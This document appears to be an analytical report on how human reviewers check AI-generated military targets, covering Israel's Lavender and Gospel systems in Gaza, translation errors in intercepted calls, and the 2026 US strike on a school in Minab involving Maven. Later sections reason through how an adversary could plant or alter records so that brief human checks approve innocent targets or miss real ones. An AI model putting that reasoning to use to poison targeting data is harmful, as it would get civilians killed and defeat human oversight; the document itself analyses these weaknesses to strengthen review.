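Expecting deception also helps. Clark argues that after 1995 American analysts should have realised how risky it was to rely heavily on imagery, since India knew what they looked for. But suspicion can also cause errors. About a year before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a satellite photographed trucks with covered cargo beside a military bunker. According to *A desert mirage* (Diamond, 2004), the pictures played a critical role in the mistaken assessment that Iraq had stockpiled banned weapons. US Senate investigators later found that analysts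 had tended to attribute missing evidence to successful Iraqi concealment. If analysts treat both suspicious objects and their absence as signs of deception, no observation can change their minds.

### How far these cases apply to adversarial inputs

Analysts may catch adversarial inputs more often than they caught these deceptions, because a decoy must look right to the person who examines it, while an adversarial input may fool only the software. A pilot who mistook a tractor for a tank had no obvious sign that he was wrong, but an analyst who sees a bomber with tyres on its wings can add the label the software missed. The experiments with altered pictures support this argument when the images are clear and the alterations are tuned to ordinary models.

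The reply depends on someone opening the image in time. Before India's 1998 nuclear tests, nobody did, even though no AI was involved. Software could have helped, because it can process every photograph within minutes and might have flagged the activity six hours before the tests. But if an adversary knows how to make the software overlook such activity, the agency is no better off than it was in 1998, and it may have fewer analysts and more confidence that nothing is happening. Even an analyst who opens the image in time needs a clearer view than the pilots had over Kosovo.

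AI may even make ordinary decoys more effective. A crude wooden launcher might not convince an analyst who finds it on her own, but she needs less evidence to accept it once normally reliable software has labelled it a launcher. The opponent then needs a decoy that fools the software and passes a quick human check, which may be easier to build than one that fools a sceptical analyst working without the label.

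### Deceptions that never became public

The historical record omits successful deceptions that nobody discovered. India's concealment of its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests succeeded, but became public because India could not hide the explosions. Investigators found the decoys Serbian forces used in the 1999 air war because NATO troops entered Kosovo.

Many failed deceptions are missing from the record as well. An agency that recognises a decoy has good reason not to reveal this, since the opponent would then build a better one. The 1995 protest shows that disclosure can help the opponent conceal its activities, although Jeremiah believed it had probably also averted a test. When a deception succeeds, the deceiver may boast of it, and the agency it fooled may exaggerate the opponent's cunning to excuse its own mistakes.

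Publicly known cases can show how a deception worked, but not how often analysts detect deception, because successful and failed attempts may become public at different rates. Suppose adversaries attempt 100 deceptions and analysts detect 60. If 10 of the 40 successful deceptions and 3 of the 60 failed ones become public, analysts will have been fooled in 77% of the known cases, although the true rate is 40%. If instead 2 of the successful ones and 20 of the failed ones become public, the figure will be 9%.

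Deceptions aimed at AI may be even harder to discover afterwards, because altering an image file leaves no physical evidence, such as a wooden tank in a field, for a survey team to find months later.

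## Reports on human review of AI-generated targets in Gaza

The most detailed public accounts of officers reviewing AI-generated targets come from the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Journalists gathered these accounts from current and former Israeli soldiers, nearly all anonymous. No source reports that an adversary attacked the software, so the accounts concern ordinary errors. But they describe what reviewers checked, so it is possible to work out which kinds of deliberate error the reviewers would have missed.

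### What six officers said about Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find people to target. They said a program called Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, looking for traits they shared with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and people who scored above a chosen threshold became potential targets. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, most of them as junior members of these groups.

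About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then approved its use on a large scale. Officers no longer had to find out why the software had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. For junior suspects, they had to check only that the person was a man, since the armed wings had no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that he listened for a male voice, spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. Other software reported when the man had come home, and the air force bombed the house if the expected civilian deaths were within the limit. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks this limit was 15 or 20 for a junior militant.

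Review had previously taken much longer. In a Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, Dwoskin (2024) reports that analysts used to confirm each target with at least two independent sources before a senior officer and a military lawyer approved it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that before the military introduced the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other sites as targets, analysts could produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year. The Gospel produced 100 a day.

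### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a statement to The Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military could attack. It said its directives require analysts to independently verify that each target is lawful, and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike. The IDF also denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

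That last denial is hard to accept. Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the military's data science and AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. Three people told The Washington Post, and an officer told the Associated Press, that Lavender scored people. The lecturer also said people make the final decisions, which agrees with the IDF's statement.

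The rest of the reply does not necessarily contradict the officers, because a directive can require a full examination while a unit at war does much less. An investigator would need the orders in force in late 2023 and the system's logs to settle the matter. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, similarly argues that outsiders cannot fully test the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

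There is less independent confirmation than the number of news reports suggests. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) relies on the same six officers as Abraham. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people and the Associated Press to six current and former members of the army, but since most are anonymous, some may have talked to more than one outlet. But the sources do not all share a motive. GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, a profile from a network of investigative journalists, quotes Abraham as saying that some of his sources are whistleblowers, while others talk openly because they think everything the military did was justified. One officer who defended the use of Lavender, and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little checking took place, said that checking a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time.

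### What the 10% error rate leaves out

If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, the errors would number 3,700. The sample was large enough for such an estimate. With a sample of 300, for example, sampling error alone would leave the true accuracy between about 87% and 93%. The larger doubts are about what the staff counted as correct and whether the result still applied afterwards.

Abraham's article describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, but also says the other 10% were not in its military wing. These are different measures, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included some of these employees. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a police officer as a correct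 result.

The threshold also changed. B. said that on days when the military ran out of targets, it attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the threshold normally increases the share of mistakes, so a sample taken at one threshold is weak evidence of the error rate at another. Nobody has reported that the staff repeated the test.

A rough comparison suggests the error rate could have been higher. According to The Guardian, US and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Even if Lavender had found all 30,000, a list of 37,000 would contain 7,000 people who were not members, or 19%. Many of these could have been members of Islamic Jihad, and the estimates may have been too low, so the comparison cannot establish an error rate. No outside body is known to have audited Lavender's error rate.

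Later disclosures have not filled this gap. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this finding does not measure how often the tools erred. In August 2025 Abraham and a Guardian journalist published figures from a classified Israeli database. According to Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025), the database named 8,900 fighters, which implied that five out of six people killed in the first 19 months were civilians. This ratio cannot show how often Lavender was wrong, because a strike that killed a correctly identified fighter and five members of his family would produce the same ratio.

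### What a voice check could detect

If B.'s account is accurate, an officer reviewed nearly every marked person, so the review's value as a safeguard depended almost entirely on how many errors the officer could correct. The mistakes attributed to Lavender can be compared with what an officer could learn from a person's voice.

| Error | Could the voice check detect it? | What a reviewer would have needed |
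|---|---|---|
| A woman is using the militant's phone | Yes | Her voice |
| His son, brother or another man is using it | No | A known recording of the militant |
| The man has the same name and nickname as a militant | No | Other identifying details |
| A police officer's contacts resemble a militant's | No | Evidence of what he does |
| The man has left Hamas | No | Recent intelligence |
| Lavender gave a militant too low a score | No, because he never reached the officer | A search of people below the threshold |

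The check was quick, and a female voice was strong evidence of an error because the army believed that the armed wings included no women. If Lavender's mistakes had been spread evenly across the population, about half would have involved women, and the check would have caught most of those. But software designed to find people who resemble militants will mostly pick men, even when it is wrong, so the check would miss most of its mistakes.

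Suppose, using invented numbers, that Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them in error, and that 20 of those 100 are women. A perfect voice check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 innocent men among 980 targets, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 8%. The conditional catch rate, meaning the share of errors that the check catches, is 20%, and more careful listening cannot raise it. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from militants who had given their phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The voice check caught none of these mistakes because the person using the phone was male.

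The officer apparently had some raw input, because he heard a voice, but it was of little use for judging the software's answer, which rested on things such as a person's contacts and movements. Listeners can identify who is holding a phone by voice only if they already know how the suspect sounds. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so in many cases there was probably no recording for comparison. The underlying information was sometimes available. The Washington Post reports that an analyst could open it with a double click, though Abraham's sources said nobody required analysts to do so.

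A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit also checked targets by using facial recognition to match live photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, and the check could reveal that someone other than the listed man had the phone. But it could not show whether the listed man belonged in the database, and some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the people identified were still active members.

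### Seconds, minutes or hours

The Washington Post gives a much wider range of review times than Abraham, reporting that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. It also reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the centre that produced targets. Before the war, a prediction from Lavender needed support from two pieces of intelligence from human sources. The military cut this to one when the war began.

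Kahn and colleagues cite this article in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, where they write that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The article supports this view better than it supports their doubts about the early reports. It also quotes people who said that at certain times officers had to confirm only that the target was male, and that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction at all. One person said that the military first halved the intelligence work, which he thought acceptable in a war, and then sometimes eliminated it.

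Review times therefore probably varied. Reviewing a senior commander or a building recommended by the Gospel might take hours, while B. was describing checks on junior suspects during one phase of the war. Abraham's sources disagree about how long that phase lasted. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. Others said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking software some weeks later. B.'s account shows that 20-second checks took place but not how common they were, and nobody has published how many strikes followed one.

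### Telling automation bias from an order

Much of the testimony does not fit automation bias, which is how many readers have interpreted the 20 seconds. The army had measured the software's accuracy at 90%, so an officer who believed it was right nine times out of ten was not overestimating it. B. and others said that they knew about the errors and that the military treated them statistically. B. also called himself a stamp of approval who added nothing, which does not sound like someone convinced by the software.

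The alternative is that officers did what their superiors asked. Kahn and colleagues allow for this, since they treat over-reliance as human error unless a procedure tells operators to carry out the software's recommendations without thinking critically about them. These kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | Suggests automation bias | Suggests an order |
|---|---|---|
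| The written procedure | It required a full check, and officers skipped it | It required only that the target be male |
| What officers did with spare time | They saw no need to open the file | They wanted to open it but could not act on what they found |
| A similar list that people had drawn up | Officers checked it more carefully | Officers checked it just as briefly |
| A test with planted errors, time and permission to reject | Officers still missed many | Officers caught most |

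Only the first two rows have any public evidence. The officers and the IDF contradict each other about the written procedure. B.'s own figures suggest he may have had time to spare, since 90 targets at 20 seconds each take half an hour. His other duties may have filled the day, but the number of names alone does not explain why he gave each one so little time.

If the centre's 300 soldiers each worked eight hours a day, they had 2,400 hours a day in total, enough to spend half an hour on each of the 37,000 people in about eight days. Five hours on each would have taken 77 days. The centre also had other work, and not every soldier vetted targets. Even so, it could have spent more than 20 seconds on each person, though it could not have fully investigated everyone at the pace commanders wanted. The 20-second checks of junior suspects therefore seem better explained by an order to approve quickly,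 or a procedure that required nothing more, than by a lack of time.

Bias may still have affected the people who wrote the procedure. Commanders who saw a 90% result and kept trusting the software after they lowered the threshold relied on it more than the evidence justified. Some officers may also have deferred to it too readily. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli military, told the Associated Press that some people might be lazy, while others might fear contradicting the machine and being wrong. The cause matters to an agency that wants to improve review, because training can make officers more sceptical but cannot give them permission to reject a target.

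A quick check can also serve to make strikes look lawful. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, presents an analysis that finds Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Both sources are highly critical of the military, but they are compatible with Kahn and colleagues' view that commanders decided how much certainty to require. The disagreement is more about whether those decisions were lawful than about whether people made them.

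### Who caught the translation errors

The best evidence about intercepted calls comes from Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, and from the Associated Press's longer version of their investigation. An Israeli intelligence officer told them that the military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages. The military said that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call it uses to identify a target.

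In one case, a translation error nearly got through review. The Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade also means "payment". The software mistranslated it, and the person assigned to verify the translation did not notice at first. Another officer, who was there by chance, spotted the mistake. He said it could have put people who were merely talking about payments on target lists.

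The same word has both meanings, so even a reviewer who knew the language and had the recording needed to follow what the conversation was about. Someone who has just read a translation about grenade launchers may well hear the call as being about grenade launchers. The officer who caught the error had no assigned role in the check, so an agency could not rely on him being there next time.

The officer also described a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which the system had attached to several people's profiles as the only incriminating evidence against them. It listed at least 1,000 students taking an exam. He said they could have been wrongly flagged as militants if he had not noticed. Anyone who opened and read the file could easily have recognised the error, but a check for a male voice does not involve reading it.

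Both successes come from one man's account of his own work. He also said he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew, so review did not stop every error in time, but he gave no numbers. Listening to the original audio was an extra step, and he worried that officers under 20 would jump to conclusions under pressure to find targets quickly.

According to The Washington Post, the military had also reduced the number of people who could do this work, as its signals intelligence division, Unit 8200, cut Arabic specialists while hiring more engineers. An internal audit found that some of its Arabic-language software failed to interpret important slang. For example, Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the two meanings.

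### If an adversary had planted or altered a record

No source describes an adversary planting false records to mislead Lavender, so this scenario is inference. Someone could plant a record that makes an innocent man look like a militant, perhaps to have a rival killed or to make the enemy waste its bombs. If the record raised his Lavender score above the threshold, his name would reach an officer, who would hear a man's voice and approve the target. The check would stop the attack only if the victim were a woman or a woman happened to have the phone, so an adversary who knew about the check could usually defeat it by choosing a man.

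The older rule, which required two pieces of human intelligence, would have been a much better defence. Suppose that each piece has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of wrongly supporting a false record, independently of the other. Out of 100 planted records, about 4 would survive a rule that requires two pieces, 20 would survive a rule that requires one, and all 100 would survive if nobody looked for any. But a second source gives no protection if the adversary controls both, as in 1944.

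A careful analyst with the full file would have a reasonable chance of catching a clumsy forgery, such as a message in the wrong dialect. She would be less likely to catch a genuine phone record attributed to the wrong person, because nothing in the record would be false. She would need to find out who had used the phone, which takes time and often a second source. Senior commanders were even less likely to notice such errors. The Washington Post reports that they did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so even a commander who knew that the software was under attack could not have told which targets to doubt.

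An adversary might instead alter records to protect real militants. Their scores would fall below the threshold, so no officer would listen to their voices. B. said that commanders demanded a constant supply of targets and accepted lower scores when the list ran short. If hiding militants shortened the list and commanders lowered the threshold in response, some of the people added would be civilians whose records the adversary had never altered.

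Investigators might not recognise either attack afterwards. In November 2023 an Israeli strike on a car in southern Lebanon killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had probably pinpointed a residence, and that the error could have come from faulty information before that or from any later step. The military denied that AI was involved in the strike itself but would not say whether it had helped to select the target. To tell a planted record from an ordinary mix-up over a phone or a house, an investigator would need the original data and a log of who added each item and when.

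## Reports on human review in US strikes supported by Maven

Officers checking junior suspects on Lavender's lists reportedly had to confirm little more than that the suspect's voice was male. American targeting has more stages of review, but a strike in Iran suggests that an error can pass through every stage even after someone has spotted it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab. No source reports that an adversary had tampered with the data, so this appears to have been an ordinary error.

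### The strike and the evidence about it

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, two people briefed on preliminary findings said that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote in a letter to the Pentagon that the school was on the Pentagon's lists of verified targets. If so, the missiles probably hit the building the planners had chosen, but the planners had misidentified it.

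Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian authorities told the *New York Times* that at least 175 people died. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists with dozens of names and could immediately match some names to body bags and caskets, which supports part of the Iranian account but not any particular total.

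An unnamed official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published the findings by 23 October, and it appears not to have done so since.

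Most of what is known about the review therefore comes from anonymous sources, often at second hand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report on the investigators' findings. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September that cites officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and its headline overstates the findings it describes, in which AI is one cause among several. A letter of 13 July from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) also relies on press reports, so it is not independent confirmation.

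These are the main points at which someone could have found the error:

| Opportunity | What reportedly happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst examined the site in 2019 | The analyst noted that it seemed to have become a school, in a tool with no link to the target database | Press reports on the investigation, repeated in the senators' letter |
| Analysts reviewed the site again in later years | Nobody updated the database | Press reports on the investigation, repeated in the senators' letter |
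| Software warned that the intelligence was old | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings | Anonymous sources who spoke to CNN |
| Commanders could request target vetting | It is unclear whether they did | *Los Angeles Times*, as The Decoder relays it |
| Civilian-harm specialists could review the site | None did | Bloomberg, as Erfan relays it |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | It did not | Bloomberg, as Erfan relays it |

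### A correct note in the wrong system

The site had changed well before the analyst's note. Working with outside experts, The Washington Post (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that Google Earth showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017. According to Erfan, a satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

The analyst who reported a school in 2019 was right, but the report went into a digital tool that did not pass it on to MIDB, the official database from which planners develop targets. In most of the experiments described earlier, the report would have counted as a caught error, because the participant's answer was final. The Decoder describes MIDB as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two intelligence databases have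 never been connected to MIDB.

An agency that wants to know how much protection its analysts provide therefore has to break the correction of an error into three steps:

P(corrected) = P(noticed) × P(reaches the planners | noticed) × P(acted on | reached the planners)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts notice 80% of wrong entries, half of their notes reach the database, and planners act on 90% of those. The agency then corrects only 36% of the errors. A test that recorded only what analysts noticed would give a figure of 80% and miss the 44% of errors that were noticed but not corrected.

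Kaine writes that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target, but no public account describes what the reviewers looked at in these later reviews. They may have opened recent photographs and failed to recognise a school, or they may have confirmed the entry without opening any. Better training might help with the first problem, while the second calls for a rule that reviewers must look at current raw input.

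Old photographs may not have been the whole problem. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the separate entrances and the play area were already there. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) infers from the date of the fence that the compound entered the database well over ten years before the strike. If both accounts are right, the label was older than the photograph, and the mistake might have been visible even in the outdated photograph.

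If each reviewer relied on the original label, the repeated approvals were no further evidence that it was correct, though they may have made commanders trust the entry more.

### Warnings that the intelligence was old

Cohen reports that senior commanders went ahead with strikes despite warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab, citing CNN, reports that the warnings were part of the software staff use to develop targets, and that analysts could not update all of the information before the strikes began. Common Dreams, also citing CNN, reports that senior officials received messages about the problem.

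The software's warnings were correct and people overrode them, so this is not automation bias in the usual sense. It resembles the Vincennes case, in which a crew rejected a correct identification, but the motive seems to have been different. If the sources are right, the commanders decided that heeding the warnings would take too long, not that they were false.

The warnings were probably also vague. An alert that a file is old looks the same whether the building has since become a school or the file is still accurate. If 400 of 1,000 targets carried such a warning and four of the 400 were wrong, a commander would see 99 harmless warnings for every one that mattered and would be tempted to dismiss them all. Rechecking all 400 might still have been manageable. At two hours per target, it would take 50 analysts two eight-hour days. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks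 planning the war.

Such a check requires qualified people, and the Pentagon may not have had enough of them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said that commands have no excuse for failing to verify their intelligence.

Target vetting is the obvious way to settle doubts about a file, but US doctrine makes it optional, according to The Decoder. Central Command reviewed targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether that review included formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign, but this judgement about proper practice doesn't show what Central Command did.

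According to Erfan, cuts ordered by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had eliminated about 90% of the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, whose job was to look for schools and clinics, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Even at ten minutes per target, one person would need about 21 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, compared with about two days for a team of ten.

### The pace of targeting

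Officials have been more open about the speed of AI tools than about human review. Stanley (2026) testified to Congress for the Pentagon that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Cooper said that AI tools had shortened some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

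Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. It also quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, filed in June in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI. According to the declaration, a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to work in Maven that helped deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 different targets within 96 hours.

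That works out to one target every three minutes, but reviewers may have had longer for each one, because many people work in parallel and staff had prepared files on fixed sites such as the Minab base long before the war. The rate matters more for targets that appear during the fighting and for the last check before a strike, when a commander who approves dozens of targets an hour can hardly open the imagery for each one.

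If Maven can assemble a strike plan in minutes but an analyst still needs two hours to confirm what a building is, the analyst's check delays the strike. Anyone who wants to keep up the pace then has a reason to skip that check.

### The dispute over AI's part

Albergotti's sources blamed people for the school strike, especially those who built the target list. In March they argued that AI would probably not have made this error, since someone could have found the school by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings. The sources said that the military mostly used AI for moving or unidentified targets, and that the Minab base was instead a fixed site planners had chosen in advance.

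Accounts of Bloomberg's September investigation give AI a larger role. In Erfan's summary, officials involved in the Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists faster, and some at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, adds that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

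These accounts are largely compatible. Albergotti's sources were mainly explaining how a school came to be on the list, while the officials in Bloomberg's account were also explaining why nobody took it off. Maven could have recommended the site simply because an old database entry described it as a naval facility. In that case the software would have passed on a human error without misreading a photograph. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. An entry that Maven ranked highly might well have looked more reliable to staff than the same entry in a list from the 1980s.

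The accounts of the warnings are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources said commanders ignored the software's warnings about old intelligence, while Bloomberg's reportedly said staff waited for Maven to flag a problem and it never did. Perhaps the alerts appeared in one system and the staff worked in another. The alerts may also have covered the age of many files without identifying a problem with this one, or commanders may have seen them while junior staff did not. A better warning might have prevented an error of omission by staff who took the absence of an alert as approval, but a commander who had already dismissed one warning might dismiss a better one too.

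Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Palantir later added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Erfan treats this as close to an admission, but the inference is weak because a supplier may add a feature when its customer discovers a need for it. If the feature was new, however, the staff who expected Maven to do this work had been relying on a check that it did not yet perform.

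Retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. He is probably right, but his statement doesn't show how much the software influenced that person. The claim that AI could have prevented the strike also doesn't show that it would have. A person had already found the school in 2019, so an AI system that found it again would have helped only if its finding had reached the target database and someone had been willing to act on it.

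### Learning from the error

Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. According to Cohen's sources, analysts completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment within a week. The third stage, in which DIA analysts usually examine all relevant imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. The sources also said Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while strikes continued.

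A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that findings submitted in April needed further work because the failures went back years. One of Cohen's sources replied that the investigation and the third stage could have gone ahead at the same time. Cooper testified in May that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* (2026). President Trump said in July that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been responsible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

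Whoever is right about the procedure, the delay would be dangerous if an opponent had caused the error. Other units would keep trusting the same database during the investigation, and the opponent could use the same method again. Quick, limited warnings to the people who approve targets would help even before investigators found the cause.

### A vehicle that people had missed in Barisha

Maven has also detected things that people missed, which can create a different problem for the reviewer. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost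 an arm.

Barakat told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

On this account the software made no error, since there was a vehicle. Someone then had to decide whether its occupants were a threat, and a detection box gives almost no information that helps with that. A second person who compared the box with the video would have confirmed the detection. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound 300 metres away, so the people who judged the vehicle probably knew little about where it had come from.

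Human review of the detection therefore could not have prevented this kind of mistake, but human judgement about the people in the vehicle might have. An opponent could cause the same kind of mistake without fooling the software, by arranging for an innocent vehicle to appear where soldiers expect an enemy.

In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Software that is less accurate on average can still find a vehicle that people have missed, so Barisha does not show that Maven was generally better than people at spotting targets.

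### Civilian harm in Somalia

The same investigation covers civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived there. Manson reports that the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, after training its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased after the military introduced AI, and that there is no evidence AI reduced it.

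The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the increase, because US policy changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which allowed commanders to strike under looser rules for protecting civilians. The number of strikes also rose, from an average of six a year under President Obama (48 in eight years) to 63 in 2019, according to Antiwar.com figures cited by Common Dreams. If the harm per strike had stayed the same, total harm in 2019 would have been about ten times as high as in an average Obama year, with or without AI.

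Calculating harm per strike would remove the effect of the larger number of strikes, but not the effect of the looser rules. Airwars estimates that all US actions in Somalia since 2007 have killed between 92 and 167 civilians, a total small enough that a few strikes that killed many civilians could change the rate for a whole period.

A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but which strikes used it remains classified. Even that comparison would measure the whole system's effect on civilians, and it would provide little evidence about human review unless the records also showed the software's errors and what reviewers did about them.

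The finding is still useful against the stronger claim that better detection by itself makes war safer for civilians. If Maven found more real fighters but commanders used it to strike more often, its accuracy and the number of civilians killed could both have risen.

### Whether human approval is enough

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was probably the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, where the witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two smaller institutes. The commission entered Abraham's article on Lavender into that hearing's record. Such testimony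 is expert opinion about the same few cases and should not count as further evidence of how often review fails.

The Minab strike supports the witnesses' point in one respect. A person could have followed the rules in approving the strike and still had no reason to doubt the entry, because the analyst's doubt had been lost earlier in the process. The strike does not show that faster software was the decisive cause, since the analyst's note went missing about seven years earlier.

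Legislators have proposed several remedies. One, a House bill introduced in July, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help if software had misread a photograph. It might not have protected the school, because the most readily available non-AI source was the target database, which was wrong. The bill would offer more protection if it required a source independent of the original entry, such as a new photograph that an analyst examines without seeing the old label.

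According to Just Security, most of the Senate's bills on military AI rely on human judgement as the main safeguard but do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or unusual outputs for further human review, which would not cover an output that confidently repeats an old error. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that AI systems used in applying force have error rates no higher than those of trained people. This is a sensible test for ordinary mistakes but a poor guide to the errors an opponent could cause.

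Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for others to then review it. In the Minab case, there seems to have been no such procedure for handling a correct observation. One simple rule would be to suspend any target that an analyst has questioned until a named person resolves the question.

### Old entries and planted entries

An outdated entry looks much like one that an adversary has planted to the next person who reads it. Either would have a plausible label, an official source and perhaps a history of approvals, and an AI that summarises it correctly would repeat the mistake. An analyst who sees only the summary is no more likely to notice the planted entry than the outdated one.

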